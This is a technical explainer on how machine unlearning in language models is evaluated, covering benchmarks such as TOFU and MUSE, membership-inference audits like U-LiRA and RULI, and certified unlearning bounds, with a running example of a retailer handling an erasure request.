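A high p-value means only that the test has not detected a difference, and with 40 questions it cannot detect a small one. The p-value falls below 0.05 only if the largest difference between the two models reaches 13 of the 40 questions. If an updated model has kept ten of the 40 answers, which is half of what TOFU contains about one author, and matches the retrained model on the other 30, its forget quality will be at least 0.16. With 400 questions the test is more sensitive, and a difference of 39 is enough.

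Forget quality is also coarse at the top of its scale. With 40 questions, a score of 0.92 means the largest difference is five questions, and 0.99 means it is four.

A p-value closer to 1 also does not show a more complete removal. If two independent samples come from the same distribution, any p-value is about equally likely, so a perfect removal could score 0.3. In TOFU the samples are not independent, because both models get the same questions. This makes the ratios more alike than the test assumes and raises the p-value.

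The test does detect a complete failure to forget. When Maini and colleagues compared the retrained model with one from which they had removed nothing, the p-value on the 400-question forget set was about 2 × 10⁻¹⁹. But the test pools all the questions, so opposite differences on two questions can cancel out. A record-by-record comparison would catch them. Forget quality also depends entirely on the probabilities the model assigns to sentences prepared in advance, so the model never has to write an answer.

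### The usual removal methods

Gradient ascent reverses ordinary training on the forget set, which raises the loss on that data. This loss has no upper limit, so running the method for too long can ruin a model. Many researchers therefore minimise the retain-set loss minus the forget-set loss.

Negative preference optimisation (NPO) weakens the push as it takes effect. Let r be the probability of a forget-set answer under the updated model divided by its probability under the original. NPO minimises

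(2/β) × log(1 + r^β)

where β is usually 0.1. At the start r is 1, and NPO pushes as hard as gradient ascent. By the time the answer has a ten-billionth of its original probability, the push has only 18% of its initial strength. That sounds like thorough forgetting, but in a 50-token answer it means that a typical token is still 63% as probable as before.

Representation misdirection (RMU) changes the model's activations, the numbers it computes between input and output. It trains the model so that text from the forget set produces activations in a neutral direction, while activations for the retain set stay close to their original values.

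### MUSE and its six criteria

TOFU contains only short answers about invented people. *MUSE* (Lee, Huang and colleagues, 2024) uses longer, real texts and judges removals by six criteria. For the person requesting the removal, the model should not reproduce the text, answer questions about it or show any sign of having trained on it. For the developer, the model should stay useful, and the method should cope with large removals and with many removals in a row.

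One of the two collections contains BBC articles from after August 2023. Lee and colleagues split them at random into a forget set, a retain set and a held-out set, so the held-out articles are valid controls. In the other collection, the Harry Potter books are the forget set and a fan encyclopedia about them is the retain set. A model can therefore unlearn the books and still answer many questions about their plot correctly.

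For the third criterion, Lee and colleagues use the Min-K% membership score. Their AUC is the chance that a random removed text has a higher Min-K% loss than a random held-out one, so an AUC near 0 means that the removed texts still look like training data. They compare the updated model with the retrained one:

privacy leakage = (AUC of updated model − AUC of retrained model) / AUC of retrained model

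A strongly negative result means that the update did too little, and a strongly positive one that it did too much, leaving the removed texts with a higher loss than texts the model never saw. Lee and colleagues accept any result within 5% of zero. On the news articles, the retrained model had an AUC of 0.47, so an updated model with an AUC of 0.5 would score about 6% and narrowly fail.

These are some of the results for the news articles. All columns except privacy leakage measure word overlap with the correct text, on a scale from 0 to 100.

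| Model | Continuing removed articles | Answering questions about them | Privacy leakage | Answering questions about retained articles |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 58.4 | 63.9 | −99.8% | 55.2 |
| Retrained | 20.8 | 33.1 | 0% | 55.0 |
| Gradient ascent | 0.0 | 0.0 | 5.2% | 0.0 |
| NPO plus ordinary training on the retain set | 1.2 | 54.6 | 105.8% | 40.5 |
| NPO plus a penalty for changing predictions on the retain set | 26.9 | 49.0 | −95.8% | 45.4 |

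Of the eight methods tested, gradient ascent came closest to zero privacy leakage, but the resulting model could not answer anything. Its zeros in the first two columns are also suspicious, because the retrained model scores 20.8 and 33.1 there without having seen the articles. Some of the words in a news story can be guessed. Lee and colleagues count scores below the retrained model's as successes, although a model with such scores does not behave like the retrained one.

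After NPO with ordinary training on the retain set, the model almost never continued an article correctly, so it would have passed an extraction test. But it answered questions about the same articles far better than the retrained model. Its privacy leakage corresponds to an AUC of about 0.97, so it gave nearly every removed article an unusually low probability.

Performance on retained data fell further when Lee and colleagues enlarged the forget set from 0.8 million to 3.3 million tokens. It also tended to fall with each of four successive removals. A retailer that updates the same model after every customer's removal request could therefore pass its first few audits and still end up with a poor chatbot.

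Newer methods have not solved these problems. *Widen the Gap, Hide the Gap* (Tiwary, Srivastava and Prathosh, 2026) tested eleven on TOFU for forgetting, retained performance, membership leakage and whether the provider could show that it had removed the requested data in particular. No method did well on all four. The paper's own remedy improved the average scores, but it drafts every reply with the original model and rejects drafts that resemble the removed data, so it is closer to an output filter than to a removal.

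### High forget quality, and the answers still come out

In *Can LLMs Truly Forget?*, Gupta, Surisetty and colleagues (2026), from the University of Massachusetts Amherst and Microsoft, tested whether models with good TOFU scores would still give the removed answers. Microsoft Research publicised the results in *Forgotten, or just hidden?* on 30 November 2026. The researchers fine-tuned Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct on all 200 TOFU authors, then used four methods to remove two of those authors. The methods included SimNPO, a simplified NPO, and AltPO, which also trains the model to give plausible alternative answers.

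They then asked the 40 forget-set questions in eight different styles. A separate language model wrote the questions and revised those that failed. Another model, fine-tuned on TOFU, rated each reply from 0 to 1 for how much of the right answer it contained. Any rating above 0.2 counted as a recovery.

| Removal method | Forget quality | Recovery rate |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 87.5% |
| NPO | 0.919 | 72.8% |
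| AltPO | 0.919 | 75.3% |
| SimNPO | 0.999 | 74.7% |
| RMU | 0.765 | 84.3% |

By this measure, three methods with excellent forget quality lowered the recovery rate by only 12 to 15 percentage points. Little of the recovery depended on clever questioning. Direct requests for a full factual answer gave recovery rates of 77.5% to 82.5%, while multiple-choice questions gave 45% to 70%.

Translating the questions into seven other languages produced a leak in only 33 of 1,116 cases. But Gupta and colleagues measured those leaks by word overlap, so the figure can't be compared with the others.

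### The missing baseline

Gupta and colleagues do not report the recovery rate for a model that never trained on the two authors, so readers cannot tell how much of the 72.8% comes from memorisation.

Some of the answers are easy to guess. In the paper's highlighted example, the question is where an author called Basil Mahfouz Al-Kuwaiti was born, and the recovered answer is Kuwait City. Another question is about his gender. Revising failed questions and trying again also makes a correct guess more likely.

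The automatic ratings were imperfect too. A human who checked ten replies disagreed with three of the ratings, which had missed one correct answer and counted two wrong answers as recoveries. In one of the wrong answers, the model said the author's parents were an architect and a journalist instead of a florist and a game developer. The researchers chose the ten replies to cover different situations, so the check does not give an error rate for the whole study.

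The conclusion depends heavily on the baseline, which is the recovery rate of a model that never saw the authors. If the baseline is 20%, the original model is 67.5 points above it, and NPO removed 14.7 of those points, or 22%. If the baseline is 60%, the original model is only 27.5 points above it, and NPO removed 53% of the excess. Measuring the baseline would have been easy, because *Measure, Don't Optimize* (2026) describes a reference model without the removed authors as part of TOFU, and calculating forget quality already requires one.

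Guessing cannot explain all the recoveries. The model updated with NPO reproduced, word for word, a 27-word sentence about how an author's parents had influenced his writing. Ratings for matching questions also correlated only weakly between methods (−0.02 to 0.29), whereas if most recoveries were lucky guesses, the same easy questions should have leaked under every method. Errors in the ratings would also weaken the correlations, however. The updated models retained some of the removed data, but the study cannot show how much.

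### Questions that are not on the list

Thaker and colleagues had already argued in 2024 that unlearning benchmarks are weak measures of progress. They asked only ordinary questions on each benchmark's topic, yet found cases where supposedly removed information came out or where unlearning had harmed the model more than the benchmark showed.

One cause is that benchmarks test removed and retained data in separate questions, while real questions often involve both. *BLUR* (2025) tested this on TOFU with a model updated by gradient ascent and a penalty for changing its predictions on the retain set. The model scored 0.586 on questions about retained authors, but its score on the retained part fell to 0.384 when each question was combined with one about a removed author. If the retailer's chatbot had the same weakness, it might give a poor answer about the return policy when the customer's message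 also mentioned the erased order.

Thaker and colleagues also point out that the test questions are public and there is usually no secret second set. Developers can therefore adjust a method until it handles those questions, even without meaning to cheat. An auditor can avoid this by writing new questions about the removed records after the developer has finished the update.

### Answers hidden inside the model

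Shone and Dunlap (2026) tested unlearning methods using WMDP's cybersecurity questions and concluded that most of the methods appear to hide knowledge instead of removing it. Their study, *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, came from Anthropic's fellowship programme. A Chinese news report by 新智元, *Anthropic拆穿AI假遗忘！46万神经元动几十个，黑客知识就复活* (2026), gives the main figures.

Some updated models chose correctly between A, B, C and D only about 25% of the time, the rate for guessing. The researchers then compared the probabilities of the answers without the letters. In 14 of 23 updated models, the right answer still ranked first for most of the questions that the model had answered correctly before the update. In several models, restoring a few dozen of about 460,000 neurons to their earlier state moved suppressed answers back to first place. In models updated with gradient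 ascent or NPO, the right answer seemed to form in the middle of the network and fall behind other answers shortly before the output.

### Further training and rounding

An auditor can also try to recover removed facts by training the model further, but training it on those same facts would teach them again. Deeb and Roger avoided this in a 2024 study by training on some of the removed facts and testing the model on others that nobody could infer from the first group. Accuracy on the tested facts returned to 88% of its level before the removal, 新智元 reports.

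The retailer could do the same with 100 removed conversations by training a copy of the updated model on 50 of them and testing it on the other 50. It should put the exactly retrained model through the same steps. If that model improves just as much, the gain comes from learning what such conversations look like in general.

Quantisation, which stores each weight with fewer bits to save memory, can also weaken a removal. With four bits, a weight can take only 16 values. If those are spread evenly between −0.08 and 0.08, they are about 0.011 apart. The updates that remove data are often much smaller. Maini and colleagues and Lee and colleagues both used a learning rate of 0.00001, and their optimiser moves a weight by roughly that much at each step. After 100 steps in the same direction, a weight would move by about 0.001, and more than nine in ten weights would still round to the same value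 as before.

Most of the stored weights would then be identical to those of the quantised original model. The rest would move by a whole step of 0.011, so part of the update would survive, and the effect on the removed answers is hard to predict. If the retailer serves a four-bit model, it therefore has to audit that model, not the full-precision version it was made from.

### When a test finds too much

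Further training can also make a removal look worse than it was. *Probing knowledge recovery in unlearned models*, a LessWrong post, reports that training on unrelated maths problems raised WMDP scores for five of six unlearning methods. In one case, the model's general knowledge score also rose, so it may simply have become better at tests. When somebody read the recovered answers, only 40–47% looked genuine. The rest had contradictory reasoning or were barely coherent.

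A study presented at the machine-learning conference ICML in 2026 examined a similar problem in reasoning models, which write out their working (a trace) before they answer. After an unlearning update, the text it was meant to remove sometimes disappears from the answers but stays in the traces. An auditor could easily conclude that the weights contain knowledge that a test of the answers would miss.

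Li, Fan and Zhuang tested that conclusion in *Auditing Reasoning-Trace Memorization Claims after Unlearning with Head-Conditioned Canaries* (2026). They trained a 7-billion-parameter reasoning model on 60 invented authors, each with a distinctive phrase as a canary, and then applied NPO to the answers only. Given the first six tokens of a phrase, the original model always included the whole phrase in its answer. After the update, it did so for 60% of the authors, but the phrase appeared in the reasoning trace for 83%.

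The researchers then replaced the trace with a short neutral sentence and left the weights unchanged. The share of answers containing the phrase fell to 37%, a change as large as the gap itself. When they repeated the experiment with another random seed, the same replacement instead raised the share to 100%.

In a second model, the gap was −92 points. NPO had not reduced leakage, and every answer still contained the phrase. Most outputs lacked the marker that should end the trace, so the software treated the whole output as the answer and found almost nothing in the traces.

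Li and colleagues stress that these results do not show that the phrases are gone. A model that completes a distinctive phrase from six tokens has very probably memorised it. They object to using the gap between trace and answer to measure hidden memorisation, because the gap also depends on the text before the answer and on how the software divides the output. They recommend repeating the test with fixed traces and calculating the probability of each phrase directly. In the first model, the correct next token was still the most probable one at 90–96% of positions, whichever fixed trace they used. They did not run this check on phrases the model had never seen, so some of those tokens may simply have been easy to predict.

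An auditor still has to examine the traces. *Trace-Channel Leakage*, another ICML paper, found canary text in 93.3% of logged traces when the training traces had contained it, and in 26.7% when they had not. If the retailer logs its model's traces, the customer's phone number could end up in those logs even if no answer includes it.

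## Comparing the updated model with retrained ones, record by record

TOFU's forget quality and MUSE's privacy leakage each summarise a whole forget set in one number, and an updated model can match retrained models on such a number while differing from them on every record. In the invented LiRA example, models trained without the customer's conversation gave it an average loss of 2.90, against 2.60 for models trained on it. For the refund letter, the averages were 0.91 and 0.90. Suppose an update raises both losses by 0.155, to 2.755 and 1.055. Their average is now 1.905, the same as models trained on neither text would give. But the conversation's loss is still 1.45 standard deviations too low, and the letter's is 2.9 standard deviations too high.

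Checking each record against one retrained model would catch this, but it would also raise false alarms, because correct retraining runs differ. One might give the conversation a loss of 2.80 and the next 3.00. The evaluator therefore needs two distributions of losses for every record, one from many retrained models and one from many models that were trained on the record and then had it removed. If the removal method works, the two distributions match for each record.

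Comparing the updated model with the original takes far less computation, but it shows only that something has changed. Tiwary and colleagues measure how far a text's log-probability falls between the original model and the updated one. For a few removal methods, this score barely separated removed data from retained data. The researchers then trained those models on the score, pushing the average fall on removed data towards 6 per token, and the separation became much clearer. A fall of 6 would raise the loss on the customer's conversation to 8.60, whereas a model that never saw the conversation would have a loss of 2.90.

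### U-LiRA: train, remove, retrain and repeat

Hayes, Shumailov and colleagues (2024), in *Inexact Unlearning Needs More Careful Evaluations*, adapted the LiRA membership test to removals. LiRA compares models that trained on a record with models that did not. In the new version, U-LiRA, the models in the first group also go through the removal:

1. Draw a training set that includes the record, train a model on it, and apply the removal method to the record.
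2. Train another model on the same data without the record.
3. Score the record with both models. For text, the score is the loss.
4. Repeat these steps many times and fit a bell curve to each set of scores.
5. Score the record with the model under audit. Divide the height of the "removed" curve at that score by the sum of the two heights.

The result is the probability that the record was in the training data and then removed, if the odds were even beforehand. When a removal method works perfectly, the two curves coincide and the result is always 0.5.

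U-LiRA also detects removals that raise a record's loss above its level in retrained models. Suppose a conversation typically has a loss of 3.30 after removal and 2.90 in retrained models, with a standard deviation of 0.10 in both cases. If its loss in the served model is 3.20, the probability that it was removed, rather than never trained on, is 98%.

For their text experiment, Hayes and colleagues fine-tuned Google's PaLM 2 on 1,000 prompts with good answers, plus 300 examples written for later removal. Of these 300, 100 were random characters, 100 revealed private details such as a named person's salary, and 100 gave false answers, such as that the moon is partly cheddar cheese. After 15 passes through the data, the model reproduced all 300 under greedy decoding. The researchers then removed one group of 100 at a time, either by gradient ascent or by further training on the retain set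 alone.

Neither method worked. U-LiRA's accuracy stayed above 80% for the private details and the false answers, while a simpler attack that applied one rule to all records did much worse and would have made the removal look successful. For the random strings, further training worked best after two passes. After that the strings became easier to detect again, and by the tenth pass U-LiRA did as well as before the removal.

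The researchers also tried dropping each string from the update once its loss reached the average under retrained models. The losses of many dropped strings kept rising anyway, probably because the model was learning to give any random string a high loss. U-LiRA was still right more than 75% of the time.

This small experiment used 20 models fine-tuned with the 300 examples and 20 without them, and used only half of each group to fit the curves. Ten scores are few for fitting a bell curve, and a text that a model has seen 15 times is easier to detect than most. In a much larger experiment on small images, Hayes and colleagues trained 256 classifiers and ran each removal method on 40 forget sets per classifier. Against the two best methods, the simpler attack was right less than 55% of the time, and U-LiRA's advantage over guessing was two to three times as large. Both attacks ranked the methods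 in a similar order, so a developer could use the simpler one to choose between methods, but not to decide whether the best of them is good enough.

One removal method also made nearly 70% of the retained images easier to identify as training data, perhaps because it trains on them again. A retailer that used this method to remove one customer's conversation could make many of the other 999 easier to detect.

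### A leak and a difference from retraining

U-LiRA assumes that a record the model never saw gets about the same score from an updated model as from a retrained one. That can be wrong, because a removal may change the model's behaviour on all similar text. Suppose an update makes the retailer's model worse at customer conversations in general. The removed conversation and a comparable one that was never in the training data now both have a loss of 3.40, while retrained models would give both 2.90. Nobody can tell from the updated model which conversation it trained on, but it clearly differs from a retrained model.

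*Rectifying Privacy and Efficacy Measurements in Machine Unlearning* (Naderloui, Yan and colleagues, 2025) presents RULI, a framework that tests for the two problems separately. Its leakage test compares the scores of removed records with those of records that were never in training, using models that have been through a removal for both. Its efficacy test compares the scores of removed records in updated models with the scores of the same records in models trained without them. In the example, the model would pass the leakage test and fail the efficacy test. RULI also fits smooth curves of any shape to the scores, because some removal methods produce scores that don't follow a bell curve.

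For text, the researchers fine-tuned two small models, GPT-2 small and Pythia-70m, on 15,000 passages from WikiText-103, a collection of Wikipedia articles. They then removed seven-token sequences using either NPO or gradient ascent, each combined with training on the retained text. In the worst case, the leakage test detected 54% of the removed sequences at a false-positive rate of 1%. That figure is rough, since 1% of the 250 unseen sequences is only two or three false alarms. The efficacy test distinguished updated models from retrained ones with 85% to 90% accuracy for every combination of model and method.

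RULI's image experiments showed that averages can also hide damage to the retain set. After each of four removal methods was applied, classifiers still got at least 94% of retained images right. But on the retained images that the original model had memorised most strongly, accuracy was between 45% and 81%, compared with 96% after exact retraining. Such images are typically unusual, and a model can get them right only by memorising them. Similarly, removing one customer's data might make the retailer's chatbot worse at answering the kind of question asked by another customer with a rare problem.

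### Which records to remove in the test

Most researchers choose the forget set at random, so it is mostly ordinary records that were hard to detect even before the removal. Du, Wang and colleagues instead used records with deliberately wrong labels in *Textual Unlearning Gives a False Sense of Unlearning* (2024). They fine-tuned language models to guess a writer's age group from a comment. A model can predict the right label for a typical comment it has never seen, but it will predict the deliberately wrong label only if it has memorised that record.

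The choice of comments changed the result for gradient ascent. With randomly chosen comments, U-LiRA found 21.01% of them before the removal and 1.63% afterwards, at a false-positive rate of 0.1%. With mislabelled comments, it still found 17.23% after the removal. The mislabelled comments are a deliberate worst case, so they show that gradient ascent can fail badly but don't measure how often it fails on ordinary comments. Naderloui and colleagues got a similar result with images. Against one removal method, U-LiRA found 1.13% of random images from one class, but 8.6% of strongly memorised images that the researchers had mixed with weakly memorised ones.

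Wei, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Underestimated Privacy Risks for Minority Populations in Large Language Model Unlearning*, studied real but rare records. They fine-tuned GPT-2 and Llama 2 7B on Enron emails containing phone numbers. In the full collection, Houston's area code (713) appears 135,307 times and Allentown's (484) once. A random forget set will almost never include an email with such a rare code.

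The researchers compared three forget sets, each 1% of the training data. One was random. Another contained the same emails with only the area code changed to the rarest one, so any difference in leakage must come from those three digits. The last contained real emails with rare area codes. They measured leakage with MUSE's formula, but with the sign reversed, so a positive result means that the update removed too little. These are some results for GPT-2 with the Min-K% test:

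| Removal method | Random emails | Same emails, rarest area code | Real emails, rare area codes |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.300 | 0.447 | 0.524 |
| Gradient ascent | 0.151 | 0.242 | 0.171 |
| SCRUB | 0.295 | 0.450 | 0.527 |
| Langevin unlearning | 0.160 | 0.258 | 0.264 |

SCRUB trains the model to depart from its original predictions on the forget set while still matching them on the retain set. Langevin unlearning uses DP-SGD, the noisy training method from differential privacy, for both the original training and further training on the retained data.

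In most of their comparisons, Wei and colleagues found at least 20% more leakage for rare records than for random ones. Much of that difference existed before any removal, as the first row shows. Gradient ascent removed a larger share of the leakage for real emails with rare codes (67%) than for random emails (50%). There were also exceptions with Llama 2, where gradient ascent went too far and, by the loss test, overshot most on the random emails. The results support the narrower conclusion that a random forget set tends to understate how much of unusual people's data remains. Wei and colleagues recommend testing all three forget sets and reporting the worst result.

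Their scores are still averages within each group, so one badly leaking email could go unnoticed. A thorough test would use rare records and compare the updated model with retrained ones on each record separately.

### Certified unlearning

Some removal methods come with a mathematical guarantee. A method is (ε, δ)-certified if, for every forget set and every set S of possible models,

Pr[updated model ∈ S] ≤ e^ε × Pr[reference model ∈ S] + δ

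and the same holds with the two models swapped. This has the form of differential privacy, but it compares an updated model with one trained only on the retain set. At ε = 50, an outcome may be about 5 × 10²¹ times as likely with one as with the other, so the guarantee is worthless.

The usual definition allows the reference model to come from any training procedure that uses only the retain set, not necessarily the developer's own. A certified method may therefore match a noisier, weaker model than exact retraining would produce. Most proofs also require a convex loss (one shaped like a single bowl), which rules out neural networks. Only a few recent methods avoid this assumption.

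The 2023 competition on unlearning at NeurIPS, a machine-learning conference, used ε to score methods that had no guarantee. The task was to remove some people's photos from a model that estimates age from a face, and 1,121 teams took part. Triantafillou, Kairouz and colleagues (2024), in *Are we making progress in unlearning?*, explain the scoring. The organisers ran each entry on many trained models and also retrained many models without the photos. For each removed photo, they tried a range of simple rules for telling the two groups of models apart by their scores. Some rules used two thresholds, because certain methods produced scores that bunched together more tightly than those of retrained models. Each rule has a false-positive rate (FPR) and a false-negative rate (FNR), which give an estimate of ε:

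ε = max{ln[(1 − δ − FPR) / FNR], ln[(1 − δ − FNR) / FPR]}

With a false-positive rate of 5%, a false-negative rate of 20% and δ = 0, the estimate is 2.8. The organisers kept the highest estimate for each photo, because a removal should withstand the strongest attack. They combined these estimates into a forgetting score and multiplied this score by the entry's accuracy on retained photos and on new photos, each relative to a retrained model's accuracy. Entries could use only about a fifth of the time that retraining takes.

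The best entries beat earlier methods. However, the highest of many estimates from a limited number of models partly reflects luck, so these values are better for ranking methods than for estimating the ε that a particular method achieves.

### Guessing what was removed

*Auditing of Unlearning Algorithms*, by Sarmasarkar, Koloskova and Koyejo, describes the stricter procedure needed to get a lower bound on ε with a controlled error rate. In its simplest form, the retailer sets aside two batches of conversations, A and B. It flips a coin to choose one, trains a model on the retain set plus that batch, and then removes the batch. The auditor sees only the updated model and guesses which batch was used. The retailer and auditor repeat this many times.

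If the method is certified with δ = 0, a model that has lost A and a model that has lost B are each within a factor of e^ε of the reference. They are therefore within a factor of e^(2ε) of each other, so the auditor's guess is right with probability at most e^(2ε)/(1 + e^(2ε)). If the auditor is right in 90 of 100 runs, the true success rate is at least about 84% with 95% confidence, so ε must be at least 0.8.

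The full version uses more batches and includes a random half of them in each run. The auditor guesses that some batches were included and an equal number were left out, and may abstain on the rest. To learn how scores differ between included and left-out batches, the auditor first does separate practice runs and fits bell curves to the scores, as in LiRA.

On text, the researchers tested only heuristic methods, which have no valid guarantee for the model used. They trained a small network on the lines of 300 Shakespeare roles and removed 33 of the roles. Further training on the retain set gave a lower bound of 16.06. Alternating between gradient ascent and ordinary training mostly gave lower bounds between 10 and 14, while gradient ascent followed by ordinary training gave 0.17.

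The bounds were much higher on CIFAR-100, a dataset of small images, where those heuristic methods often exceeded 50 or 60. Gradient ascent reached 79.5 with a randomly chosen forget set, although it had been almost undetectable on Shakespeare. The highest bound, 142.5, came from a method that estimates how the removed data shifted the weights and reverses the shift. This method has a proof for convex losses, but the audit shows that the proof provides little assurance for a neural network.

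Two methods whose guarantees cover neural networks gave very different results. One, model clipping, limits the size of the weights and adds noise before training further on the retain set. Its lower bound was close to zero even with settings that guaranteed only ε = 100,000.

That result cannot establish that the guarantee holds, and the audit's design made refuting it nearly impossible. The researchers tested model clipping with six batches of 750 images, because smaller batches would have given the auditor too little to detect. There are 20 ways to choose three batches out of six, and by the paper's formula, even perfect guesses in all 100 runs would have produced a lower bound of only about 3.2. The researchers audited the heuristic methods with 4,500 single-image batches, which allows far higher bounds. The results of zero and 80 are therefore not directly comparable, although it does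 matter that the auditor did barely better than guessing against model clipping.

The researchers also tried two simple convex problems, where audits should be more accurate, to see how much of the gap came from the auditor. For a guaranteed ε of 5, their best lower bounds were 0.29 and 1.45. The conversion from guesses to ε also assumes that δ is zero, so strictly it can refute only guarantees with δ = 0.

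### Deleting from a chatbot's memory

A chatbot can also hold personal data in its memory of a conversation, without any change to its weights. The developer can then easily produce the ideal reference by running the model again on the conversation with one exchange left out. Ramesh (2026) used this method in *Can an AI Assistant Really Forget?* to compare deleting a record with never having stored it.

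The study used a modified version of Google's Gemma 3 4B that labels each stored piece of memory with the exchange it came from. To delete an exchange, the software excludes its pieces and recalculates how much weight the others get. The remaining pieces stay as they are, even though the model computed some of them after processing the deleted exchange.

Ramesh asked 18 questions about stored records, 200 times each. When the record was present, the model output the exact phrase at least once for all 18 questions, even when the prompt told it to forget the record. After deletion, it did so for three questions, the same three as when the record had never been stored. By this extraction test, deleting the record worked as well as never storing it.

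A LiRA attack on the model's answer probabilities still found a difference. With the scores for 16 records pooled, the AUC was 0.517, close to chance. But when Ramesh calculated the AUC separately for each record, all 16 values were above 0.5, with a median of 0.67 and a maximum of 0.73.

Pooling can hide a signal in this way if typical scores vary widely between records. For example, suppose 16 records have scores that are far apart, and each scores slightly higher after deletion than if it had never been stored. Within each record, the attack separates the two cases perfectly. In the pooled data, most pairs compare two different records, and the deleted one scores higher in only half of those. The pooled AUC is therefore 17/32, or 0.53.

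Deletion also saved no time. In the tested implementation it took about 25 seconds, as long as rebuilding the modified model's memory from the conversation. Rebuilding the unmodified Gemma's memory took 0.7 seconds. A developer who can rebuild that quickly has little reason to use an approximate deletion.

### The number of training runs

Record-by-record tests on trained weights need many models:

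| Test | Training and removal runs |
|---|---|
| U-LiRA on PaLM 2 | 40 fine-tuning runs and 120 removals |
| U-LiRA on images | 256 training runs, and 10,240 removals for each method |
| RULI on text | 60 shadow models |
| Batch-guessing audit of a heuristic method | 60 runs of training plus removal |
| Batch-guessing audit of model clipping | about 1,100 such runs for each setting |

Sharing models between records reduces the computation needed. For 1,200 image records, Naderloui and colleagues estimate that RULI takes about 36 times as much computation as training one shadow model, and U-LiRA about 270 times as much.

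The retailer can do this for a model fine-tuned on 1,000 conversations, but it could then simply serve a retrained model. The audit is more useful for testing a removal method that the retailer plans to use for many later requests. The result applies to that method with similar data, settings and forget sets, so a much larger request would need a new trial. To check one served model, the retailer can skip the removals and compare that model's loss on the conversation with the losses of models retrained without that conversation.

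Nobody can do the same for a large pretrained model. Hayes and colleagues cite an estimate of more than $100 million for training GPT-4, so even 20 retrained copies would cost over $2 billion. Naderloui and colleagues warn that tests of individual records may be impractical for production-scale language models. A developer can run these tests on much smaller models, or on a fine-tuning stage added to the large model, but neither directly shows how well a removal works on text from the large model's original training.

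## A release gate that exact retraining did not pass

A developer who has updated a model after an erasure request must decide whether to serve it, usually without dozens of retrained models for comparison. With a release gate, the developer runs a removal audit and serves the model only if it passes. *Unlearning at Scale* (Abdullah X, 2025) describes a complete system with such a gate for GDPR erasure requests, and reports a test of parts of it on a tiny language model. The gate would have blocked the updated model, but it would also have blocked a model retrained without the removed records.

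### Finding the other copies

A customer's conversation may exist in several versions, such as an edited copy that the retailer uses as an example of a good answer. X's system therefore expands each removal request to include similar texts before it changes the model. It gives every text a short fingerprint using SimHash, which gives similar texts similar fingerprints, and searches the training data for near neighbours of the requested record. It adds matches that are close enough to the forget set, then searches for neighbours of each addition until it finds nothing new.

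Repeating the search catches edited copies of edited copies, but it can also pull in unrelated records. If two conversations count as neighbours because both contain the retailer's refund letter, the search may spread from one customer to dozens of others who never asked for erasure. With stricter thresholds, it may miss a paraphrase that shares few words with the original. X does not report how many copies the search finds or how many unrelated records it adds. The thresholds also affect the audit, because the reference model must be retrained without the same enlarged set.

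### Four ways to update the model

A controller then chooses among four methods, picking the one that meets the request with the least computation. The first is to delete an adapter, a small set of extra weights that a developer trains while the model's own weights stay frozen. If the affected data went into only one adapter, deleting that adapter removes everything the model learned from the data, along with what the adapter learned from everyone else. If the retailer had trained a single adapter on all 1,000 conversations, deleting it would leave the base model, and the retailer would have to train a new adapter on the other 999.

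If the record appeared only in the last few training steps, the system can undo those steps. This requires storing how the weights changed at each step, which takes about 2.6 GB per step for a model with 1.3 billion parameters, before compression. For urgent requests, the system can apply a quick approximate update. It raises the loss on the forget set, making smaller changes where the model is more sensitive, and then trains briefly on the retain set.

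X's system uses exact replay by default to remove a conversation. It loads a checkpoint from before the model first saw the conversation and repeats the later training steps without it. A program can repeat a training run exactly if it uses the same random seeds, data order, hardware and software. During training, the system writes a 32-byte log entry for every small batch, with the seed, the learning rate and a code that identifies the examples. A log of 800,000 batches takes up about 26 MB. The loss must be a sum over the examples in a batch, not an average, so that leaving one out doesn't rescale the others. The result should then match, bit for bit, a model trained without the conversation on the same sequence of batches.

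X demonstrated this in a six-step training run, in which two steps contained only data to be removed. The replayed weights were identical to those from true retraining. The demonstration ran on a CPU, and X leaves the harder case of many GPUs working together to future work.

Replay can take almost as long as retraining. X puts the longest replay at one interval between checkpoints, but that holds only if the model was first trained on the record after the latest checkpoint. If the retailer makes ten passes through its conversations, each one is first used, on average, halfway through the first pass, so replay has to repeat about 95% of the training.

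The controller's pseudocode differs from the text in two ways. In the text, the system can undo recent steps only if every step that used the record is stored, but the pseudocode checks only the latest one. After ten passes, it could undo the customer's last appearance and leave the other nine. The text also describes the urgent update as temporary, but the pseudocode ends the process once that update passes the gate, so the approximate model would stay in service. X's prototype does not include the full controller, so these may be slips in the description. If a developer followed the pseudocode, though, the audit would be the only safeguard in both cases.

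### Five tests, and a run that failed one

Every updated model, including one produced by exact replay, has to pass four leakage tests and one utility test. Replay is the last resort, so the design has no next step if the replayed model fails.

X tried the tests on a very small version of GPT-2, trained for 200 steps on 2,009 invented texts, 45 of which were to be removed:

| Test | Requirement | After replay | After true retraining |
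|---|---|---|---|
| Membership AUC | Near 0.5 | 0.423 | 0.411 |
| Mean canary exposure | Below a threshold | −1.820 bits | −1.824 bits |
| Targeted extraction | At or below baseline | 0% | 0% |
| Recall of near-copies and paraphrases | Not specified | Not reported | Not reported |
| Perplexity on retained texts | Within a set margin of baseline | 45,418 | 45,414 |

X acknowledges that both membership scores are outside the acceptance band and that this configuration would not pass a production gate. The retrained model never saw the 45 texts, so the removal was complete and the failure shows a problem with the test.

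The paper does not give enough detail to identify the problem. X defines the AUC in one place as comparing removed records with matched controls, and in another as comparing them with the retain set. Under the second definition, even a perfect removal should give a score away from 0.5 if the model has memorised anything, because it was still trained on the retained records. The two groups of texts may also differ in difficulty. Running the membership test on the untrained model could have shown this, but X did not compute leakage scores for that model. Chance may have contributed too. With only 45 removed texts, the AUC of a perfect removal typically has a standard deviation of at least 0.04, so 0.411 is about two standard deviations below 0.5.

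The other results provide little evidence because the model had learned almost nothing. Perplexity is e raised to the power of the loss, and a model that guesses evenly among all the tokens in its vocabulary has a perplexity equal to the vocabulary's size, which is 50,257 for GPT-2. Before training, the tiny model had a perplexity of 50,414, slightly worse than even guessing, and training lowered its loss only from 10.83 to about 10.72. A model in that state cannot reproduce a passage, whatever it trained on. X also does not report any tests on the model trained on all 2,009 texts, where an extraction test should succeed, so the 0% result after removal could have been the same before removal.

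The utility test has the same weakness, because even the untrained model's perplexity is only 11% higher than the retrained model's. The perplexities after replay and retraining differ by only 0.01%, which X takes as evidence that replay tracks retraining closely.

The replay in this run was also incomplete. It started from a checkpoint saved after the model had seen some of the 45 texts, so the replayed weights differed from the retrained ones. X reports this and treats the run as a check of the mechanics. On the gate, however, a model with some remaining influence from the removed texts scored nearly the same as a model with none.

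### An exposure below zero

The reported exposure is impossible under the original definition, which has a minimum of 0 bits.

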